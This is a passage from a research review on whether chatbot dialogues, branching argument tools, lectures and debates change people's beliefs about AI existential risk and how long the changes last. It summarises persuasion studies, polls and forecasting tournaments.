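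This is a good argument for collecting objections from real sceptics, as Gates did, instead of guessing them, and for making menu entries specific. "We can switch it off" covers both the engineer's objection and the philosopher's, but "companies already sell kill switches" would take the engineer straight to a relevant reply. Second-level branches can supply some of what a conversation adds if the tool's makers know which counterarguments readers usually raise.

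A chatbot is better suited than a menu to reasons that nobody anticipated. The whycare user who thought five of the six chambers were loaded didn't need a fact about AI, and no menu was likely to include that position, but the chatbot handled it badly too. That advantage depends on the model responding to the person's reasons, and Costello's unpersuaded participants often complained that the AI hadn't engaged with their points.

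Prewritten answers have a clear advantage in accuracy. Two people could check all forty answers in the hypothetical tree, about 12,000 words, in a few days. A chatbot writing 300 words per reply would produce that much in forty replies, and its makers could check only a sample of them. The 2025 accuracy figures are for older models, but in the 2026 experiments some models were still far less accurate than the human persuaders, while others were more accurate.

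A tool can also combine the two formats, as AISafety.info's chatbot does. A short tailored opening that connects the prepared answer to what the person said might provide much of the benefit of a tailored message, while leaving the facts in text that someone has checked. None of these experiments tested this combination.

Cost is unlikely to rule out chatbots. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes research that put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, which were easier to scale up. Getting people to take part is the harder problem. Even among paid participants, more people dropped out of Costello's conversation than out of the single message, and a visitor who would leave a chatbot after one reply might still read one good page.

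## How long do the changes last?

A branching argument tool could change minds for longer than an essay if its initial effect were larger, so more of it remained a month later, or if its effect faded more slowly. Some dialogues have changed beliefs for at least two months, but there is little evidence that their effects fade more slowly than those of written text.

### A larger effect or a slower fade

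When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o about British political issues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. They give no matching figure for the 200-word message alongside this result, so we can't tell from it which format's effect lasts longer.

Suppose a written message moves people by 7 points and a conversation moves them by 10, which is close to what Hackenburg's team found, and both keep 40% of their effect after a month. The message's effect is then 2.8 points and the conversation's is 4. The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.2, though both effects faded at the same rate. The conversation still has the larger effect after a month, but its effect is not more durable. If the message had kept 57% of its effect, the two would be about equal.

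Small gaps are also hard to detect. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 700 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap, and about 4,400 for the 1.2-point gap. They would have to recruit more than that at the start, because some people never answer the follow-up. A follow-up that finds no significant difference between two formats is therefore often weak evidence that the gap has disappeared.

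### A tailored dialogue against a textbook passage

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) is the best comparison of formats over time. Its 375 participants rated how strongly they believed 16 claims about psychology, including the myth that we use only 10% of our brains. Each then explained why they believed the claim they had rated highest.

A third of them had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which knew their reasons and argued against the claim. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the same subject, which took about as long. The rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated. These are the average ratings of people who completed every survey:

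| Belief in the claim (0 to 100) | Before | Just after | 10 days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored dialogue | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The next table gives the differences between the groups, adjusted for people's initial beliefs, with 95% intervals in brackets. The immediate figures cover all 375 participants, and the later figures cover only those who completed every survey.

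| Gap in points | Just after | 10 days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue ahead of textbook | 9.8 (3.0 to 16.5) | 12.2 (3.0 to 21.3) | 8.1 (−1.1 to 17.3) |
| Dialogue ahead of unrelated chat | 36.6 (29.8 to 43.3) | 29.1 (19.5 to 38.7) | 20.0 (10.3 to 29.6) |
| Textbook ahead of unrelated chat | 26.8 (20.0 to 33.6) | 16.9 (7.5 to 26.4) | 11.9 (2.3 to 21.4) |

The dialogue's lead over the textbook had hardly changed by two months, falling from 9.8 points to 8.1. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the two had converged, because the gap was no longer statistically significant. But the interval at two months ranges from a 17-point lead for the dialogue to a one-point deficit. The dialogue probably kept some of its lead, but the study was too small to confirm it.

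Both formats lost much of their lead over the unrelated chat, mainly because belief also fell in the chat group. The dialogue group's average fell by 39 points at first and was still 34 points down after two months, or 88% of the initial fall. Over the same two months, the chat group's average fell by 14 points without any correction. After subtracting the chat group's fall each time, the dialogue's effect was 35 points at first and 20 after two months, which is 58% retention. The textbook's retention, calculated the same way, was 47%. The intervals are too wide for this difference to show that the dialogue faded more slowly. Mason and Geller's two kinds of text also kept nearly equal shares of their effects after two weeks.

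The chat group's ratings may have fallen partly because the researchers picked the claim each person believed most strongly, and some of those ratings were high by chance. Everyone also explained their belief and then rated it repeatedly, which may have led some people to doubt it or look it up. Without the chat group for comparison, the dialogue's effect would have seemed much more durable than it was.

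Dropout rates differed between the groups. By ten days, 5.6% of the dialogue group, 0.8% of the textbook group and 6.4% of the chat group had dropped out. By two months, the figures were 11.2%, 8.0% and 20.0%. People who dropped out had started with much the same beliefs as people who stayed, but their beliefs may have changed by a different amount since.

The dialogue's early lead also has several possible causes. Corbett and Tangen call the textbook passage a refutation, but they designed it to address the myth only indirectly, so it was closer to the expository texts in the refutation studies. The dialogue named the mistake, answered the person's own reasons and let them reply. A page that named the myth and answered the most common reasons for believing it might have narrowed the gap.

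People found the dialogue more engaging than the textbook (85 versus 75 out of 100), but those who chatted about unrelated topics were nearly as engaged (82) and learned nothing about the myth. High engagement therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's effects will last.

### Follow-ups of dialogue alone

The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from the first conspiracy dialogues, described in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the first of two experiments, belief fell by about 21% among people who discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI and by 1% among people who chatted about something else. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points.

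The researchers found that the immediate effect had not changed significantly ten days or two months later. At two months, the estimated change was almost exactly zero, with an interval extending not much more than two points in either direction. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

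This result needs some caution because only the first experiment had follow-ups. The journal *Science*, which published the work, also issued a notice in 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. It says that the researchers had not screened participants quite as the article described, and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public dataset. These errors give little reason to doubt the main finding. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the team still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* also quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that two independent experiments at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results.

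The longest follow-up is in Sheen's *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. GPT-3.5 wrote messages of up to 100 words in favor of allowing people to buy and sell kidneys, and participants could reply three times. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Of the 632 people who began the study, 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

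Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI became more favourable, with an effect size of 0.42 immediately afterwards, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen weeks. The last two could easily be due to chance. Sheen still reports a lasting change, because this group's support was higher after eighteen weeks than before the conversation (4.27 against 3.95 on a nine-point scale). The control group's average hardly moved, so some of the effect may well have lasted. But a change within one group is weaker evidence than a difference between two, and 45% of the participants had dropped out by week eighteen.

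Sheen also reports that, of four styles of argument, only stories still had a significant effect after seven weeks. Their effect size was 0.22, while the others were between 0.14 and 0.19. Those figures are too similar to show that the effects of stories last longer, so they don't justify filling an AI risk tool with anecdotes.

The effects of older, one-way messages have faded at very different rates. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes one experiment in which a way of framing a bill raised support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.41 points (58%) remained after ten days. In another, a style of news coverage made people more cynical about politics by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and only 0.02 points (5%) remained after a week. The choice of comparison could make dialogue look more or less durable than text, so only a study that follows both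 formats on the same topic can show which lasts longer.

| Study | Last follow-up | How much of the dialogue's effect was left | Follow-up of a written version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Two months | Nearly all | No written version |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36% to 42% | No figure given alongside |
| Sheen | Eighteen weeks | Perhaps a third, but possibly none | No written version |
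| Corbett and Tangen | Two months | About 58% | Yes, with about 47% left |

None of these studies followed up with people who had used a menu of prepared objections. The nearest evidence comes from the French vaccine chatbot from Altay's team, whose users were no longer more positive about vaccination than the control group after one to two weeks.

### Why beliefs drift back

Forgetting is the simplest explanation, and it fits Kendeou and O'Brien's account, in which a correction never erases the old belief.

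Sheen's second study suggests that people may not need to remember an argument for it to have a lasting effect. The study covered kidney markets and free trade, and a week after the conversations Sheen asked people to write down an argument the AI had made. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Perhaps a striking conversation persuades people more, or perhaps people remember a conversation better because it changed their mind. Either way, a tool could shift someone's stated risk probability for months while they forget the reasons. If the tool was meant to inform people rather than persuade them, that would not count as success.

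People also hear the old claim again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* reviews research that found repetition makes a statement easier to process and therefore more believable, even to people who know it is false. A reader may accept that a capable system could resist shutdown and then hear three colleagues who haven't read the tool's reply say that someone would just pull the plug. Disagreeing with them may be awkward.

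The effects of the conspiracy dialogues may have lasted so well partly because participants heard their theory less often afterwards. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed a conspiracy theory they believed became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. But the researchers measured only what people intended to do, and they didn't follow up with this group.

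Forgetting explains the fading in Sheen's study better than hearing the other side again does, because the effect shrank within weeks and kidney markets rarely come up in conversation. Both explanations could apply to political issues such as those in Hackenburg's experiments, which are in the news constantly.

Corbett and Tangen suggest another possibility, that a chatbot's clear, personal explanations feel true because they are easy to follow, and that this feeling wears off. This would explain why a dialogue's effects faded faster than a textbook's, but their own averages hardly show that they did. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the changes after their conspiracy dialogues lasted long enough to be a sign that people had thought carefully about the evidence.

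With AI risk, drifting back can also be reasonable. Someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 16% after using a tool may later read Thorstad's papers, find them convincing, and return to 10%. A follow-up survey that records only the estimate would count this as fading, as if the person had forgotten the tool's arguments, so researchers should also ask for reasons. A control group matters even more than usual, because a month of AI news could move everyone's estimate up or down.

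AI risk is probably more like a political issue than a conspiracy theory, since people keep coming across arguments on both sides and no fact settles the matter. Makers of these tools would be safer assuming that 40% of the change will last, as in Hackenburg's study, than that nearly all of it will, as in Costello's.

### Does a change carry over to other beliefs?

A lasting change would be more valuable if it also affected claims the tool never discussed. Costello and colleagues asked about 15 common conspiracy theories as well as the one each person had talked about. Average belief in these theories fell slightly, by 3.1 points, immediately after the conversation and was still 2.5 points lower two months later.

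Corbett and Tangen found nothing similar for psychology myths. People who stopped believing that we use only 10% of our brains were no more likely than the other groups to stop believing that body language reveals liars. Corbett and Tangen think this is because conspiracy theories support one another as parts of a wider worldview, while psychology myths are mostly separate mistakes.

As with conspiracy theories, people who believe one objection to AI risk seem more likely to believe others. A good answer to one objection might therefore weaken the others, but the others could also gradually lead the reader back to the one they gave up. Nobody has tested which of these happens.

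The evidence on later events is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* includes two follow-ups, but neither measured whether people still rejected the theory they had discussed. The first took place two months after the first attempt to assassinate Trump, when a gunman was again found near him. People who had discussed their theory with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about the second incident.

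The other follow-up took place about a month after the Charlie Kirk experiment and asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Of the 1,042 believers, 872 returned. Those who had talked to the AI were no less likely to suspect a conspiracy in the shooting. The difference was 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

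The researchers also estimated how much of each person's immediate change had carried over to other beliefs a month later. They estimated 12% for beliefs about the church shooting and 19% for other popular conspiracy theories. These figures don't measure how much of the original change lasted. They are also correlations, which the researchers call only suggestive. Both follow-ups combined people who had read the list of facts with people who had chatted about something irrelevant, so they can't show whether the effects of dialogue carry over better than those of text.

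Judging a new claim without help seems harder still. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. At each session they judged whether four news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 points on the items it discussed. But by the fourth week, people's accuracy on new items right after using it was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they mistook more fake items for real ones. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance.

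The study gives good reason to doubt that being corrected teaches people to correct themselves, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot made them worse at spotting fakes. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much accuracy would have fallen through tiredness or boredom, and 28 of the original 105 participants dropped out.

The way the chatbot helped may have mattered. People tended to be more accurate on fake items before getting help if their chatbot asked guiding questions, and less accurate if it gave away the answer at the start. The researchers checked many such strategies and didn't assign them at random, so this evidence is tentative. It is still relevant to tools such as whycare that offer more explanations than questions, because someone who receives a finished answer about kill switches may be no better prepared for the next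 company's safety claim.

### Does repetition help?

People who forget an argument could read it again. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested whether repetition helps, using messages about climate change. The researchers gave 2,588 people either one message or three messages spaced two days or a week apart, and followed them for up to ten weeks after the first message. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term.

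Repeated visits to an AI risk tool can add little lasting change if most of each gain fades between visits. Suppose each visit raises a reader's stated risk probability by five percentage points, and 40% of any gain remains after each month. A month after the first visit, two points are left. A second visit then raises the gain to seven points, of which 2.8 are left a month later. After a third visit and another month, 3.1 points are left. However many monthly visits the reader makes, the gain a month after the last one will never exceed about 3.3 points.

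Repetition would help much more if it also slowed the fading. If the second visit raised monthly retention from 40% to 60%, 4.2 points would be left a month later instead of 2.8. Corbett and Tangen recommend testing short follow-up conversations at intervals for this reason, but they gave people only one conversation. The misinformation study had three sessions, but each covered different news items, so it didn't test this either.

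A reader who returns to a branching tool could see the same reply again, or could say what has since made them doubt it and get an answer to that. The climate experiment is evidence only about sending people more messages. Answering new doubts might make the effect last longer because it deals with objections people meet after they leave, but it depends on readers coming back, and most of these studies paid participants to do so.

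## What happens when the subject is AI risk itself?

No published trial has compared a branching AI risk tool with an essay. Researchers and campaigners have given people arguments about AI risk and then asked what they thought, but the arguments came as short paragraphs, headlines, a public lecture, interviews or months of organised debate. People new to the subject sometimes became more worried, while well-informed sceptics hardly changed their views, even after spending dozens of hours on it.

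### One paragraph, with and without counterarguments

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested AI Impacts' list of arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 people. They report the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

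The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, but no replies to them. For example, one argument on AI Impacts' list is that people who agree about what is good in today's world might, if AI gave them far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The counterarguments are that human values may be fairly similar, and that the same worry applies to anything that gives people power.

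Most people who changed their estimate in this poll lowered it. Grace and Young came to suspect that the counterarguments were the reason, partly because estimates rose overall in the two polls that left them out.

| Change in stated risk probability | Lowered it | Kept it the same | Raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poll, with counterarguments (40 people) | 21 people (53%) | 12 people (30%) | 7 people (18%) |
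| Largest poll, without them (500 people) | 15% | 65% | 20% |

About the same share of people raised their estimate in both polls, but many more lowered it when they saw counterarguments. This fits O'Keefe's finding that unanswered counterarguments make a message less persuasive. However, Grace and Young compared separate polls instead of assigning people at random, and the first poll was tiny, so the polls may have differed in other ways.

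If the explanation is right, the unanswered objections in a menu could lower readers' estimates too. One reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply. They thought this might reverse the effect again, but hoped it would cancel the effect of merely seeing a counterargument and leave the effect of the argument itself. In the example about human values, the reply might be that few other inventions could give one group so much power so quickly. None of the four polls included such replies, although adding them would be an inexpensive way to test the central idea behind branching tools.

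### An argument about music

In the largest poll, the average estimate rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would still appear about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

As a control, Grace and Young also included the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* suggested that this was because it *is* a compelling argument that AI will contribute to music. Ratings of how compelling an argument is may therefore be a poor measure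 of whether it made anyone more worried, and whycare's helpfulness ratings have a similar problem.

The probability question did a little better, because the music argument came third from the bottom at raising estimates. But the answers were still very noisy, and one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

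The wording of a question can affect people's risk estimates far more than any argument. In a separate public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. If estimates depend this much on wording, a change of one or two percentage points after reading an argument is hard to interpret. Randomly assigning people to formats would still allow a fair comparison, but only with a large sample and the same question for everyone.

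The noise also makes the ranking of the arguments unreliable. With about 45 people per argument, one that really persuades 20% of readers could easily appear to persuade anywhere from 8% to 32%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools. Arguments about AI as a rival species or agent came next.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace and Young because campaigners use it so often. It probably did worst because it gave 5% as an example of the risk experts see, while the median respondent initially estimated 11%. Some people may have lowered their estimates because they found the argument convincing.

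### Headlines and slogans

The largest randomised tests used even shorter material. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks without reducing concern about immediate harms.

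These experiments give a tool some evidence against the objection that talk of extinction is a distraction, at least as far as public concern goes. They don't show whether governments or research funders get distracted. They are also a weak test of argument, because a headline gives people a reason to think a danger exists without explaining how it would come about.

Even short material can appear persuasive when researchers ask people to judge their own change of mind. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. In Grace and Young's largest poll, which asked people for the estimate twice, only 20% raised it. The material differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But people who are asked whether they were worried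 by a catastrophe they just read about can easily guess the expected answer.

Some campaigners care more about what people will do than what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 people saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

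Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst on average. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect an AI takeover to their own lives. The test can't show whether any of these explanations is right.

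The study also can't show whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs. Participants had to rank the messages against each other, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all six made people more worried. The researchers also didn't observe anyone signing a petition. The result is a reason to doubt that a slogan about extinction is the best way to attract visitors to a tool, but the study didn't test what would happen once those visitors started reading answers.

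A newer test, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), suggests that abstract messages can also work. The claim that "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better than the argument it replaced. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. A tool that covers only the five steps of the argument for AI risk would not answer this objection, because it is about policy. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

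### A lecture with the objections included

The study that came closest to testing a full argument with answers to objections took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

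*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among them, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose more, from about 50% to about 70%, but people answered by choosing ranges such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points.

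| How much people had heard about AI risk before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain why the newcomers moved more. The newcomers may have moved more because most of the arguments were new to them.

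The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to some counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

The audience was too unusual to show how sceptics would respond. People who come to a lecture with this title are probably interested already, and their average estimate beforehand was about 50%, three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. To answer the Harvard question, people also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

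The study also had no control group and no later follow-up, and the speaker helped write it. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may still feel some pressure to agree. Around half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and those who found the event unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in the second one.

Even if the whole six-point rise was real, the talk alone might have produced it. Testing whether the objections helped would require a second audience that heard Soares speak for an hour without interruption.

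The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose most. A campaigner would welcome this, but people building a tool meant to inform should be more cautious, because an hour with one advocate, even one facing good questions, gives a newcomer little reason to be sure of a number that specialists dispute.

### Six months after an interview

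Gates's 97 interviews with AI researchers were closer to a live branching conversation. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, Gates presented arguments for AI risk and discussed the researcher's response. The interviews also had a much longer follow-up than the polls or the lecture.

*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% of the researchers who answered a follow-up five to six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 86 people contacted, 82 replied (Gates, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*). That response rate is rare for a follow-up this long, so dropout can't explain much of the result.

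However, we can't tell from this question which way people's views changed. A researcher who considered the arguments properly for the first time and decided they were weak could also report a lasting effect. Gates had no comparison group, so some people may have credited the interview with changes that came from six months of AI news. Some may also have reported an effect to be polite to their interviewer.

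Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49). Researchers' views about AI risk and about when advanced AI would arrive didn't predict whether the interview affected them.

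The transcripts contain some more direct evidence. Thirty researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these cases and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that those four had reconsidered step 1 of the argument. This doesn't necessarily mean they had become more worried, since seven of the nine put human-level AI at least 50 years away, including four who said 200 years or more.

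### Four months of debate

Some people have argued about AI risk for far longer than a website visitor would. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. They included experts on particular global threats and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants wrote out their reasons, read one another's, and could earn money for persuading others.

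According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about events so distant that they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. Their teams consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, many notes seemed hasty, and feedback often took more than a week, by which time one participant had usually forgotten the details. About half of the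 experts dropped out.

Participants in the institute's next project barely converged, even though it avoided many of these problems. A chatbot that replies in seconds would avoid most of them, but that may not be enough to bring people closer to agreement.

### Sceptics and worriers look for their cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group were all experts. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median forecasts:

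| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

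The concerned group's probability estimate fell by five percentage points, while the sceptics' rose by 0.02. The changes were more similar when measured in odds, which fell by a quarter for the concerned group and rose by about a fifth for the sceptics. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is a problem for tool makers who assume that sceptics mainly need to hear a good reply to their objection. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it left out anyone who might have found the arguments easy to accept. The twenty-two participants also can't represent sceptics in general, and they knew much more than a website's typical visitor.

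The groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI is coming than about how soon it would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

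The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

An invented example shows how a good crux can narrow a disagreement so little. A concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and expects METR to find the abilities with 60% probability. The finding would raise their estimate to 27%, and its absence would lower it to 22%. A sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and the finding a 20% chance, and would move to 3% with the finding or 0.5% without it. The gap between their estimates starts at 24 points, stays there if METR finds the abilities, and falls to 21.5 if it doesn't. If the chance of the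 finding is 40%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 22.5 points. If both had given the finding the same probability, they couldn't have expected it to narrow the gap at all.

The two groups' best cruxes also mostly differed. The concerned group's tended to involve alignment research, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations would change their minds. For such readers, the switch-off branch should probably start with tests of what AI systems have done when someone tried to shut them down, and leave the reasoning about goals for later.

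Another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers changed their minds. A website can tell readers that some experts are worried, but it can't easily offer the opinions of peers whose judgement they trust.

People's minds may not be unusually hard to change on AI risk. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars in other fields who had collaborated with their opponents, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% called it complicated. Many respondents came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. The AI risk participants summarized each other's views accurately, which suggests a similar gain in understanding that p(doom) doesn't measure.

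### Disagreement after rapid progress

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and AI has advanced faster than either superforecasters or experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

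These results are evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but they don't show who is right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. People's accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

Informed people still disagree about AI risk in late 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do, and they want more work on making society resilient.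 Eight months earlier, Soares told the Harvard audience that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten everyone with extinction.

More examples of rapid progress would do little to settle this disagreement, because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan already expect it. For a reader who shares their view, a branching tool would need to address whether automated research leads to superintelligence and whether slow-moving institutions would hold back its effects. The sceptics and the concerned group failed to resolve their disagreement on the second question in 2023.

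## Do argument maps and deliberation platforms help people weigh both sides?

The sceptics and worriers who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk in 2023 could summarise each other's arguments by the end, even though their estimates barely changed. Some tools are designed to build this kind of understanding. They display a whole debate, or help a group see where its members agree and disagree, without promoting a conclusion. People seem to gain more from these tools when they have to write or respond to something than when they only read.

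### Kialo's pro-and-con trees

Kialo is a debating website where users build a tree of short claims. According to *GraphNLI* (2022), which uses data from 1,560 Kialo discussions, the top claim is the thesis, and every other claim supports or attacks exactly one claim above it. If the thesis were "We can always switch AI off", the engineer's point about kill switches would go beneath it as a pro. Someone could then add a con under that point, saying that these products control only today's agents. In most AI risk tools the worried side automatically gets the last word, but on Kialo neither side does, because anyone can suggest a further claim.

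Users also vote on each claim's impact, on a five-step scale from none to very high. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020) collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics and found more votes at the high end of the scale than at the low end. This may be because most of the claims are good, or because people vote mainly on claims they like. A vote for high impact doesn't show that the claim changed the voter's mind.

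On the debate platform Kialo, moderators decide which suggested claims to accept. Beck, Neupane and Carroll (2019), in *Managing conflict in online debate communities*, took part in Kialo for ten months and saw that moderators hold positions on the topics they moderate, which causes conflict between them. The researchers suggest displaying those positions on the site. AI risk tools could display their editors' positions too, since most of those editors think the risk is serious.

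There is less evidence on whether trees make readers more balanced. *Socratrees* (2018) reports that users of a similar tool said splitting an argument into small, separate discussions made it easier to see where they agreed and disagreed, and that people would be more likely to read both sides. These were opinions, and nobody checked what the users read. Kialo Edu's *What Kialo has been up to in 2025 (so far)* (2025) cites a report at Level IV of the US government's standards for educational evidence, the lowest level, which requires a good reason to expect a benefit but no study that found one.

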